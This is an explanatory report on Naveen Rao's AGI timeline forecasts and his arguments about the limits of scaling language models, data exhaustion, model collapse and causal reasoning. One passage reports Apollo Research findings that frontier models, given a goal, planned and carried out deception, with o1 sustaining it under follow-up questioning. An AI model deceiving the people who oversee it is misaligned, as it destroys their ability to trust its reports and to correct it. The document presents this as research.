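# Naveen Rao on AGI timelines and the limits of scaling language models

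## Naveen Rao's career and his forecast for human-level AI

Naveen Rao is an engineer and neuroscientist who has founded three companies that make hardware or software for artificial intelligence (AI). He expects machines that reason and understand cause and effect to arrive within the lifetime of people alive today, most probably in the 2030s or 2040s. He argues that making language models larger will not be enough to produce them.

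Rao grew up in Kentucky in a family of doctors and discovered AI in middle school through Isaac Asimov's science fiction, according to an interview published by the venture capital firm Amplify Partners (*Building Deep Tech Beyond the SaaS Playbook*, 2024). He studied electrical engineering and computer science, worked as an engineer, and then took a doctorate in neuroscience at Brown University. In 2014 he founded Nervana Systems, one of the first companies to design chips for AI. Intel bought it in 2016 (Buntz, *Databricks VP of AI*, 2025) for more than $400 million (Sourcery, *Brain-Inspired AI Chips*). His second company, MosaicML, worked on making AI models cheaper to train. Databricks, which sells a platform for managing company data and training models on it, bought MosaicML in 2023 for $1.3 billion (Beltran, *Databricks CEO thinks we're on the verge of an 'intelligence revolution'*,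 2023). Rao led AI at Databricks until 2025, when he left to start Unconventional AI, which designs energy-saving chips (TBPN Digest, *Naveen Rao's Unconventional AI raises $475M seed*, 2025).

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Scaling means improving such a model by increasing its training data, computation and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches humans across most mental tasks, though people set the threshold differently.

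### A former "scale maximalist"

Rao believed in scaling for much of his career. He described his change of mind in November 2024 on IBM's podcast *Mixture of Experts*, in the episode *Scaling AI, agent-led future and race to AGI*. The other speakers were the host, Tim Hwang, and two IBM managers, Kate Soule and Anthony Annunziata. In Learning Library's transcript, *Will Million‑GPU Clusters Arrive?*, Rao says he was "a scale maximalist for a long time" and recalls that Nervana designed its chip from the start to work in large groups.

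Rao attributed the industry's attachment to size partly to psychology. He said that making a system bigger is a fun engineering problem, and that each step up brings new puzzles, such as communication delays between machines. He admitted that the pursuit had "seduced" him too, but said that engineers eventually have to solve problems for a reason other than enjoyment. Asked whether scaling would break in 2025, he answered that it already had, although he still expected some diminishing returns from larger models.

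This is a plausible account of engineers' motives, but it is weak evidence about whether scaling works, because people can enjoy enlarging a system that also keeps improving as it grows. Rao's case therefore depends mainly on his technical arguments about data and probability.

### His objection to the term AGI

"AGI is a stupid term because it's not general," Rao told Amplify Partners in December 2024. He called what lies behind it "constrained math". An LLM estimates conditional probabilities, meaning how likely each continuation is given the text so far. In Rao's view, doing this one operation well does not make a machine general. On the podcast, he had also complained that people were treating superintelligence within two years as a foregone conclusion when nobody had solved or even defined ordinary intelligence.

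The complaint about mathematics applies to LLMs and is a reason not to call them AGI, but it isn't a reason to drop the word as a name for some future machine. A system that performs a narrow operation may still have broad abilities, because the simplicity of the rule that trained it doesn't determine the range of tasks it can do.

His complaint about definitions has held up better. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

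### The forecast of November 2024

In the last part of the podcast, Rao put the chance of human-level AI at about 30% within 10 years and 95% within 30. He described his bounds as 10 to 30 years, or late 2034 to late 2054. The transcript has no speaker labels, but the exchange identifies him. Annunziata had just said that human-level AI was a very long way off. The next panellist disagreed and framed the forecast around causality, which Rao had raised twice before in the episode. A third panellist then objected to the framing, which leaves Soule as the objector and Rao as the forecaster.

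Rao predicted "something that does reason and actually does understand causality", which the label "human-level AI" describes only loosely. Understanding causality here means knowing what would happen if one acted, rather than which things tend to occur together. Annunziata had offered a broader definition, equivalence to the human capacity to know, reason and perceive, and Rao answered with this narrower one. It does not require a machine to match people at every mental task, replace workers or surpass human intelligence.

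Soule objected that researchers already use causal models widely in fields such as drug discovery. She asked whether the panel meant better causal reasoning or something closer to a mind with a will of its own. Rao seems to have meant a general ability rather than a specialised tool, but he named no test for it, so two people could disagree about whether a machine in 2034 fulfilled his prediction.

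### What the two probabilities imply

Rao's figures imply a view about pace. Let λ be the hazard rate, the chance per year that the breakthrough comes, given that it has not come yet. If λ is constant, the chance of no breakthrough after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). A 30% chance of a breakthrough within 10 years means that e^(−10λ) = 0.7, so λ is about 3.6% a year. The chance of no breakthrough within 30 years would then be 0.7³, or about 0.34, and the chance of a breakthrough about 66%.

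Rao put the chance of human-level AI at 30% within 10 years and 95% within 30 years. The chance that it hasn't arrived must therefore fall from 70% to 5% over the last 20 years. Solving 0.7 × e^(−20λ) = 0.05 gives a hazard rate of about 13% a year for that period, so his forecast implies that the yearly odds rise nearly fourfold after the first decade.

That is a confident position. Ten years without success would be some evidence that the problem is harder than it looked, and a forecaster who took that evidence seriously would lower the odds for the following years. Rao leaves only a 5% chance that the problem takes more than 30 years or is never solved.

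His two figures are consistent with many paths between them, and the table shows three. In the first, the hazard rate is 3.6% for ten years and 13% afterwards. In the second, the rate rises smoothly from zero (a Weibull curve). The third connects the cumulative probabilities with straight lines.

| Date | Two flat rates | Smoothly rising rate | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 11% | 4% | 9% |
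| November 2029 | 16% | 9% | 15% |
| November 2034 (Rao's figure) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| November 2044 | 81% | 74% | 63% |
| November 2054 (Rao's figure) | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Even odds reached | mid-2037 | end of 2038 | early 2041 |

The median therefore falls between 12 and 16 years after the podcast. Rao did not state a median, and the figures, especially the early ones, depend on the choice of curve.

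### Why he expects a slow start

Rao's main reason is that people extrapolate in straight lines. They see a technology improve every year and assume that two more years will bring the next big thing. He thinks they overestimate short-term progress and underestimate long-term progress because technologies grow exponentially. He said that improving by 5% or 10% a year adds up to a lot by about the seventh year.

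Compounding makes only a modest difference in that example. Growth of 10% a year for seven years produces a gain of 95%, compared with 70% in a straight line, and at 5% the figures are 41% and 35%. Rao used a much steeper rate in April 2025, when he told Buntz that AI costs had fallen fourfold every year since 2021, so that a $100 million project would cost $25 million a year later and about $6 million a year after that. Seven years at that rate would cut costs by a factor of more than 16,000. But such rapid improvement would also bring large changes in the first two or three years, so it gives little support to the idea that the short term will disappoint.

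Events since the podcast count against the first half of his rule. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. AI experts underestimated that progress. The general public underestimated it even more, as did superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events. Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, though only slightly, since what they expected in six months took between six and 18. Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but AI reached 94% by September.

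One of Todd's examples is a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, conducted within weeks of Rao's forecast. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054, the same year as Rao's outer bound. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

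This evidence weakens Rao's general presumption that near-term forecasts are hype, but it doesn't refute his dates, since a machine might do research mathematics and still lack causal understanding in his sense. The presumption works better for the economy, where Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and were right.

Rao gave another reason for dismissing claims that AGI would come in 2025. He said in November 2024 that a real breakthrough would be visible "a year ahead of time pretty clearly" and that he could see no such thing. This claim fits a hazard rate that starts near zero, as in the table's middle column. But it is hard to apply because Rao did not say what the early signs would look like. By autumn 2026, some prominent people in the field thought AGI had arrived, while others thought it was more than a decade away. Either the breakthrough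 was still over a year away or the warning is less clear than Rao expected.

He also suggested that the dispute over dates matters little. He said that nobody much cares whether the airplane came in 1903 or 1910, and that in 50 years the difference between three years and ten won't matter either. (This remark also has no speaker label, but it answers Annunziata and repeats Rao's argument from exponentials.) The difference does matter to anyone who has to act beforehand, though he is probably right that it won't matter to historians. A government with ten years can write rules, test them and correct its mistakes, while one with three may only manage to write them. If Rao is also right that the breakthrough becomes obvious only a year ahead, anyone who waits for certainty will have just that year to act. A few years are decisive in his own business plan too. TBPN Digest reports that he expects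 an energy crisis in three to four years and has given Unconventional AI five years to produce hardware that factories can make.

### "Maybe five or ten years"

In April 2025, five months after the podcast, Rao told Buntz that AI able to form an intention, act on it, check itself and learn was "maybe five or ten years out", which would mean 2030 to 2035. That sounds shorter than his earlier estimate.

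Rao changed his target as well as his number. In November he was forecasting reasoning and causal understanding, and in April he was talking about intention and learning from mistakes. The new target looks harder by his own account, because he had said on the podcast that nothing can have agency unless it understands the causal nature of the world. If so, a machine with real intentions is no more likely to exist by any given date than one with causal understanding. His November figures put the chance of causal understanding at roughly 10% to 18% by April 2030 and a little over 30% by April 2035. Someone who holds those figures would not ordinarily describe the harder target as five or ten years away.

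So either Rao had become more optimistic or he was speaking loosely, and the second seems more likely. He gave the estimate in a few words, beginning with "maybe", and attached no probability to it. The four-part description of the target is Buntz's paraphrase. The November forecast, which includes two probabilities, is the better statement of his view.

No later date from Rao has turned up in his interviews or posts on X. Rao and Bornstein's *The 80-Year Bet* (2025), a conversation recorded for the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, covers causality and what it might mean for AGI. The firm also lists a segment on whether Rao's new chips bring AGI closer, but the published summary gives no timetable. In the later discussion that Sourcery describes, Konstantine Buhler, an investor in Rao's company, predicts that machines will do the vast majority of cognitive work in 20 years.

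### Rao beside other forecasters

Ali Ghodsi, who was Rao's chief executive at Databricks, said in December 2025 that AGI had already been achieved. His standard, he explained in TIME's *The CEO Who Believes AGI Is Already Here*, was the machine he and his colleagues had imagined in a computer science laboratory two decades earlier, one that could talk, reason and find patterns in huge quantities of data. He repeated the claim to Bloomberg in June 2026, adding that AI does not need to get smarter and only lacks context about the organisations that use it, according to CEOInterviews.AI's *Ali Ghodsi on AGI*.

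Ghodsi and Rao differ mostly in vocabulary. Both think that present models are very useful, and Ghodsi also says that AI will take decades to change society fully, as electricity did when it replaced steam. Their one real difference is that Ghodsi counts what LLMs do as reasoning and Rao does not. TIME notes that Databricks earns most of its money from ordinary companies that want to use existing AI, which gives its executives a reason to play down the race to superintelligence. Both men did so, Ghodsi by saying that AGI was already here and Rao by saying that it was far off, so commercial interest does not explain their disagreement.

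Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, disagrees with Rao about when AGI will arrive, not just about what the term means. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'* that in October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, after giving a range of three to five earlier in the year. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has also proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew by 1911 can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Full human cognition includes reasoning about causes, so this target is at least as demanding as Rao's. Hassabis expects to reach it by about 2029, while Rao's figures give a 9% to 16% chance of reaching Rao's own target by then.

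Some serious researchers still consider a longer timeline like Rao's plausible. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who studies risks to humanity's future, told Wiblin (2026) in July that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. Ord had seen the progress of 2025 and early 2026, whereas Rao gave his probabilities before it.

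## Why he says more data and larger models are not enough

Rao expects a long wait for AGI because he thinks today's method will stop being worthwhile before it produces a machine that understands causes. On the November 2024 podcast, he described LLMs as "conditional probability estimators" and argued that no data set can reveal every conditional probability, so more data will always help, but by less and less. He concludes that the field needs a new paradigm, something closer to reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error.

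### Counting sequences

In Learning Library's transcript, Rao says the heat death of the universe would come before anyone uncovered all the probabilities. A rough calculation shows the scale of the problem. LLMs read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible sequences of ten tokens. A large training set has about 10^13 tokens, and only one ten-token sequence can start at each position, so the set covers at most one possible sequence in 10^37. Most of the 10^50 sequences are gibberish, but even if only 100 tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10^20 sequences, ten million times as many as the training set could hold.

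The arithmetic is right, but it is only a problem for a machine that memorizes its training text. A lookup table that recorded which token followed each ten-token sequence could not predict what follows a new one. A neural network has to fit its training text with a limited number of parameters, so it does best when it finds regularities that cover many sequences. For example, there are nearly 10^20 ways to pair two ten-digit numbers, but nobody needs to see them all to learn addition, because one short procedure works for every pair.

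Developers check for this kind of generalisation by testing models on text that was not in the training data. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI start-up Magic describes using private code and recent research papers, excluding any document that shared a run of 96 characters with its training data. Its best model could still compress the unseen code from 8 bits per byte to about 0.19, far further than a lookup table could.

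Two parts of Rao's argument still hold. A network's estimates are likely to be worst where data is scarcest, on rare facts and unusual situations. LLMs also need far more examples than children or animals, which observe a little, act, and update their expectations. Rao said on the podcast that this way of learning gives more compact representations, and that causality is a compact way to describe the world. So he accepts that a good representation can get around the counting problem, but doubts that a machine can find one by observation alone.

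Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes nearly the opposite view. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he writes that modern AI methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Counting sequences doesn't show which view is right.

### What more data buys

Researchers had measured diminishing returns well before the podcast. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

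L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. L is the average of these values over all the tokens in a text. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable.

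The team estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. Its Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and the formula gives it a loss of about 1.94. Doubling the data multiplies the data term by 2^(−0.28), or 0.82, and lowers the loss by 0.029. The next doubling requires twice as much new text and lowers the loss by 0.024, and the one after that lowers it by 0.020. Halving the data term takes about 12 times as much data.

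These constants describe models from 2022, but the pattern persists. In 2026, Magic trained four models, each with roughly ten times the computation of the one before. Their losses on unseen code were 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte. So both Rao and the people he disagrees with accept that returns diminish. They dispute whether small reductions in loss bring large gains in ability.

Annunziata argued on the podcast that unsupervised agents were a distant prospect because errors compound over many steps. But small gains in accuracy can also compound on long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. If its accuracy rises to 99.5%, it completes the task 61% of the time.

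Loss also doesn't fully determine a model's ability. It measures how well the model learns to predict text in pretraining, the first stage of training, and doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

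Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how common this is. For 19 reasoning models with public parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, he predicted each model's score on a general capability index from its pretraining loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the pace of the best open models overall. That share is uncertain (35% to 75%), and Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to closed models such as OpenAI's. Still, it suggests both that Rao was right to look beyond pretraining for progress and that pretraining accounted for a large share of it.

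### "I think it already broke"

Rao claimed that scaling had already broken, not just that it was giving diminishing returns. To support this, he challenged the panel to name a model bigger than GPT-4, or bigger than 1.6 trillion parameters. He added that companies had probably built one, but "it didn't do anything all that special".

The challenge had literally been met in 2021, when the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters. That model had little lasting influence, which fits Rao's remark. But Soule offered another explanation for the absence of giant products. A company can keep its largest model in-house and use it to train smaller ones, because nobody wants to pay to run a trillion parameters on everyday tasks. In that case, the products are missing because large models cost too much to run, and their absence is little evidence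 of whether larger models are better.

Since then, at least one model has passed Rao's mark of 1.6 trillion parameters and done well. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot said it approached the performance of Fable, the leading model of the American company Anthropic, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026). *月之暗面开源 Kimi K3 模型，2.8 万亿参数* (杨, 2026), on the Chinese news site DoNews, reported that in Moonshot's tests Kimi K3 came behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of every other model. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models, so outsiders can't tell how many others have passed 1.6 trillion.

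Kimi K3 differs from older designs in more than size, though. It is a "mixture of experts", a network divided into many parts that uses only a few of them for each token. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that 16 of 896 experts are active at a time, which comes to 104 billion parameters, or about 4% of the total. Moonshot says that changes to the architecture, training methods and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, K2, at turning computation into ability. Rao had allowed for this, saying that a larger model might yet bring advantages, "but there's got to be more to it".

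Rao also argued from biology that whales and elephants have larger brains than people but haven't had the same impact on the world, so human intelligence must come from the right mix of scale, architecture and environment. The comparison holds for brain size, but elephants have fewer neurons than people in the cerebral cortex. *The Elephant Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel et al., 2014) reported 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, about three times the human number, but nearly all of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex had 5.6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in ours. Some whales have more cortical neurons than people, so Rao's point stands for them.

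The comparison shows that a larger brain of one design does not necessarily outperform a smaller brain of another. But a company that enlarges its own model keeps most of the design fixed, so a closer parallel is between humans and other primates. Herculano-Houzel's earlier work found that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. On that evidence, human intelligence arose partly by scaling up a good design.

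### Running out of text

Rao and Soule agreed on the podcast that developers had run out of data. This is separate from the argument about probabilities, which concerns how much another trillion tokens would help.

Developers have so far gained a lot by choosing better training text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models by pairing each year's public training methods, from 2019 to 2025, with each year's public text collections. Better data cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. In 2019 the collection was OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. By 2025 researchers were drawing on the whole web and training classifiers to pick out the useful pages.

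That is a strong reply to the idea that data could no longer improve models, but Patel and Han warn that careful selection may matter less for large models, which have room to absorb poor text along with good. They also note that selection can help only so much when the supply of data is fixed. Developers would then need synthetic data, meaning text written by AI models.

In August 2025 Rao warned that this path leads to "model collapse". According to the summary of The New Stack's podcast interview *Databricks VP*, he expected LLMs to train on AI-generated content instead of real-world data, which would compound inaccuracies.

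Suppose a rare phrase occurs in one sentence out of 10,000, and a model writes 10,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase, in which case a successor trained only on those sentences cannot learn it. Repeating the process removes rare material first and eventually leaves repetitive text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) did this with a small language model and Wikipedia articles, training each generation on the output of the last. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original articles in each round, the damage was minor.

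Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) followed up on that last result in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They compared replacing the old data in every round with adding the new synthetic text to it. Language models got steadily worse with replacement but not with accumulation. The researchers also proved that in linear regression, a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if the old data is replaced, but never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first round's error if the data accumulates. Accumulation is closer to developers' real situation, since they can keep the human text they already have.

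Some kinds of synthetic text can help. Kang and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. When the amount of data was large, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Models trained on textbook-style passages that a model had written from scratch did worse and showed some signs of collapse.

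Rao identified a real hazard, and his advice to keep AI grounded in reality matches the remedy. But developers can avoid this hazard, so it gives little reason to expect progress to stop. It is less certain whether synthetic text can replace new human text at the largest scale. Patel and Han did not test this, though they write that they have no active reason to expect it to fail.

### The loss record of 2026

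The best test of Rao's claim about scaling came two years after he made it, when Pachocki published the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models in November 2026, starting with GPT-3.5. The loss was measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code held out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a paper for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year in the earlier period and about 17% a year in the later one.

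OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 seems to support Rao. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between the two models, and that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from later stages of training. OpenAI's private figures would therefore have confirmed what Rao described in November 2024.

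His explanation is more doubtful. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment, gw (2026) says that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. If so, the flat stretch doesn't show what happens when a company does scale up. Don't Worry About the Vase names GPT-4.5 as an exception and attributes it to the model's larger size.

The later acceleration also calls for caution, because the sample of code is small and Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Critics have also noted that recent models train more heavily on code, which would make them look more capable on this test than they are. Ivanov's study reduces this concern, because open models gave much the same results on code and on ordinary web text. Kaplan (2026) has since published Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and loss falls over time there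 as well.

If the acceleration is real, Rao's case depends on what caused it. Under the 2022 formula, steady growth in data and parameters brings smaller gains each year, so a sudden speed-up requires either an enormous increase in scale or a better method. Lowering Chinchilla's loss by 0.156 through scale alone would take nearly 700 times as much computation. This is only a rough guide because OpenAI's code sample has its own constants, but it makes it hard to believe that the speed-up happened without better methods.

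The comment by gw proposes a mixture of better methods and more computing power. Brockman described an OpenAI model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research it had saved up, and then used computing power that had grown in the meantime. Magic's results show how much methods can contribute. Magic says dozens of changes to architecture, training and data let it match the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese system, with about one-fiftieth of the computation.

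OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from better methods. Raschka would like to see the same plot against training computation. Even that might not separate the two, because many methods help substantially only in large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a method saves 10% in a small training run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Patel and Han add that much research on model design has made greater scale possible by preventing failures that appear only in very large runs.

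Scale and improvements in architecture and training text probably both mattered, which weakens the claim that scaling "already broke" but supports Rao's milder statement that scale is "not the only ingredient". It gives less support to his call for a new paradigm, because models with better architectures and better-chosen text still estimate the next token from the ones before it, which is the operation he said would run into its limits. If developers have found anything like the paradigm he wanted, it is in the training after pretraining, when models learn by trial and error.

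## What he says language models lack: causality, intention and learning from mistakes

Rao calls for trial and error because he thinks LLMs lack abilities that observation alone cannot supply. On the November 2024 podcast he said they extract patterns but miss the causal relationship, "I do this and that happens." A month later he told Amplify Partners that they can't do counterfactual reasoning (working out what would have happened if something had been different) and don't simulate outcomes before deciding. He said the next advance would be machines that break a problem into sub-goals, which he called "giving a machine intention". In April 2025 he told Buntz that real agency also requires learning from one's own mistakes.

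Intention and learning from mistakes both depend on understanding causality. A system that can't foresee the effects of its actions has no basis for choosing sub-goals, and it learns little from a mistake unless it can tell which step went wrong.

Rao told Buntz that a person who lies intends to lie, whereas LLMs "don't intend to do anything", so he sees their hallucinations, the false statements they present as fact, as flaws in a process. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) offers an explanation consistent with his view. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so developers who train towards such scores get models that guess.

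Some false statements by language models look deliberate. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research gave models a goal and put them in situations where deception would serve it. Several models wrote out a deceptive plan and then followed it, and OpenAI's o1 kept up its deception in more than 85% of follow-up questions. These were lies if intending means holding a goal and choosing words to serve it, but if it requires a felt wish, no test of behaviour can show whether the models were lying.

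### When observation gives the wrong answer

Suppose half the patients with some disease are severely ill. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The table covers 1,000 patients.

| Patients | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | Did not take it | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (500) | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild (500) | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
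| All (1,000) | 500 | 250 (50%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

Patients who took the drug recovered less often than those who didn't (50% against 70%), although the drug raised recovery by ten percentage points among both severe and mild cases. The overall comparison is misleading because doctors gave the drug mainly to people who were already likely to do badly. If they gave it to everyone, 65% would recover (200 severe and 450 mild patients), compared with 55% if they gave it to nobody.

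The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that keeps the two questions apart. P(recovery | drug) is the recovery rate among people who happened to take the drug. P(recovery | do(drug)) is the rate if someone intervened and gave it to everybody. Both average the same two recovery rates, but with different weights:

P(recovery | drug) = 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65

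A system that knows each patient's severity can calculate both, but it also has to know that the severity came before the drug. If doctors had instead assigned the drug by coin toss, and "severe" described each patient's condition a week later, the same table would mean that the drug makes people worse, since 80% of those who took it became severe, compared with 20% of the others. The right comparison would be 50% against 70%, which would favor avoiding the drug. A million more patient records wouldn't show which situation was the real one, so Rao is right in this case that more observation of the same kind does not help.

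Counterfactual questions are harder still. Suppose a severe patient took the drug and did not recover. Would she have recovered without it? Even a perfect experiment can't answer that if it only shows that 40% of severe patients recover with the drug and 30% without it. The drug might help 10% of them and harm none, in which case she would not have recovered without it. Or it might help 40% and harm 30%, in which case half the patients in her position would have. To know which is true, a doctor needs to know how the drug works in the body.

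### What text can teach about causes

LLMs are trained on much more than patient records, including reports of experiments, instructions with their results, and explanations of how drugs work. To predict how the report of a clinical trial continues, a model has to estimate what happens when someone intervenes. Its estimate is still a conditional probability, but the condition is a sentence such as "doctors assigned the drug at random".

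A system can learn to experiment by watching. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained agents only to imitate recordings of an expert who intervened on a set of variables to find out which affected which. When the agents could act for themselves, they ran useful experiments on new combinations of variables and used causal links that never appeared in their training data. So a system can gain causal skill from observation, provided that it observes someone else's experiments and can act for itself once trained.

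Tests of causal reasoning in LLMs have given mixed results. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Kıcıman and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two familiar quantities, such as altitude and temperature, causes the other. It was right 97% of the time. A model can answer such questions by recalling what people have written. To avoid this, Jin and colleagues used abstract variables in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023), describing how they were related and asking what followed. For example, if A and C are unrelated but each correlates with B, and there are no hidden causes, then B must be an effect of both. The 17 models they tested did little better than chance.

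Reasoning models have since done better than those older models, but their remaining weakness in 2025 was close to the one Rao had named. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), Vashishtha and colleagues used computer programs to pose questions about interventions and counterfactuals that a model could not answer from memory. The accuracy of strong models of the time, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, fell by 25% to 40% when the questions changed from interventions to counterfactuals. When the researchers trained smaller models, imitating worked examples helped only on similar problems, while reinforcement learning produced skills that carried over to new kinds of problem. This gives some support to Rao's remedy, although the models that benefited were LLMs.

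Theory supports his claim that agency requires causal understanding. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) studied agents whose surroundings change, for example through a new rule about who gets a drug. They proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if its regret, the gap between its results and the best possible, stays low across a large enough set of such changes. The model becomes exact as regret falls to zero, and the proof shows how to reconstruct it from the agent's decisions under each change. In a 2025 follow-up with David Abel and Alexis Bellot, they proved that an agent that reliably reaches a wide range of goals requiring many steps must contain a model that predicts the effects of its actions. The model must be more accurate when the goals are longer.

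These theorems also create a difficulty for Rao, because they place no condition on how the agent learned and so don't exclude learning from text. If competent agents must have causal models, then an LLM's success as an agent in many unfamiliar situations is evidence that it has one. This evidence is imperfect, because nobody can test an agent under every change the proofs require. But Rao cannot accept the success and still deny that LLMs have any causal understanding.

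Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, holds a view close to Rao's. In a podcast discussion that StationLM summarises, Misra describes LLMs as performing Bayesian inference (updating probabilities as evidence arrives) but thinks they still lack lasting learning and a grasp of causes. He cites Einstein's discovery of a new causal model of the world as an example of what is missing. This is a much higher standard than the drug example, which most people would also fail without training.

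### Learning by acting

Rao bases his alternative on how children and animals learn. On the podcast, he said that a child tries something, gets a reward or a penalty, and adjusts, without being shown every possible way to do the task. In animals, he said, acting and adjusting happen "kind of all at once".

Acting helps to separate causes from correlations. When a child puts a block on a machine and it lights up, she knows that she chose when to put it there, just as researchers who assign a drug by coin toss know that the severity of a patient's illness didn't decide who got it. *Racing for cause*, an article from the Canadian research institute CIFAR, describes a researcher who studies how children work out what makes such a machine go. At first the researchers moved the objects themselves, but the children always wanted to try.

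Rao said that AlphaZero and AlphaFold, two systems from DeepMind, were "very much on the right track", though their designers hadn't yet solved the problem of scale. AlphaZero is a good example because it started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, played against itself, and adjusted its network towards the moves that its search and the results of its games favoured. But it learned much less efficiently than an animal does, needing 44 million games to learn chess. It could play that many because a computer can simulate a game quickly and the rules determine who won. AlphaFold fits his argument badly, because it was very successful at predicting the shapes of proteins but learned to do so by observation, mainly from structures that biologists had already worked out.

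The second remedy he offered Amplify was to replace the single large model with a "compound AI system" of smaller parts that engineers can test separately. He compared an LLM to a slab of stone across a stream and a compound system to an engineered bridge. In a compound system, engineers would do much of the work of breaking a task into pieces.

### Whether reasoning models prove him right

Machines can rarely practice so easily outside games, and one that starts from nothing would almost never stumble on the solution to a hard problem. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* explains why researchers expected LLMs to help. Reinforcement learning had produced systems that mastered Go and the video game StarCraft II, but mathematical reasoning seemed to require broad knowledge and some creativity, which LLMs already had.

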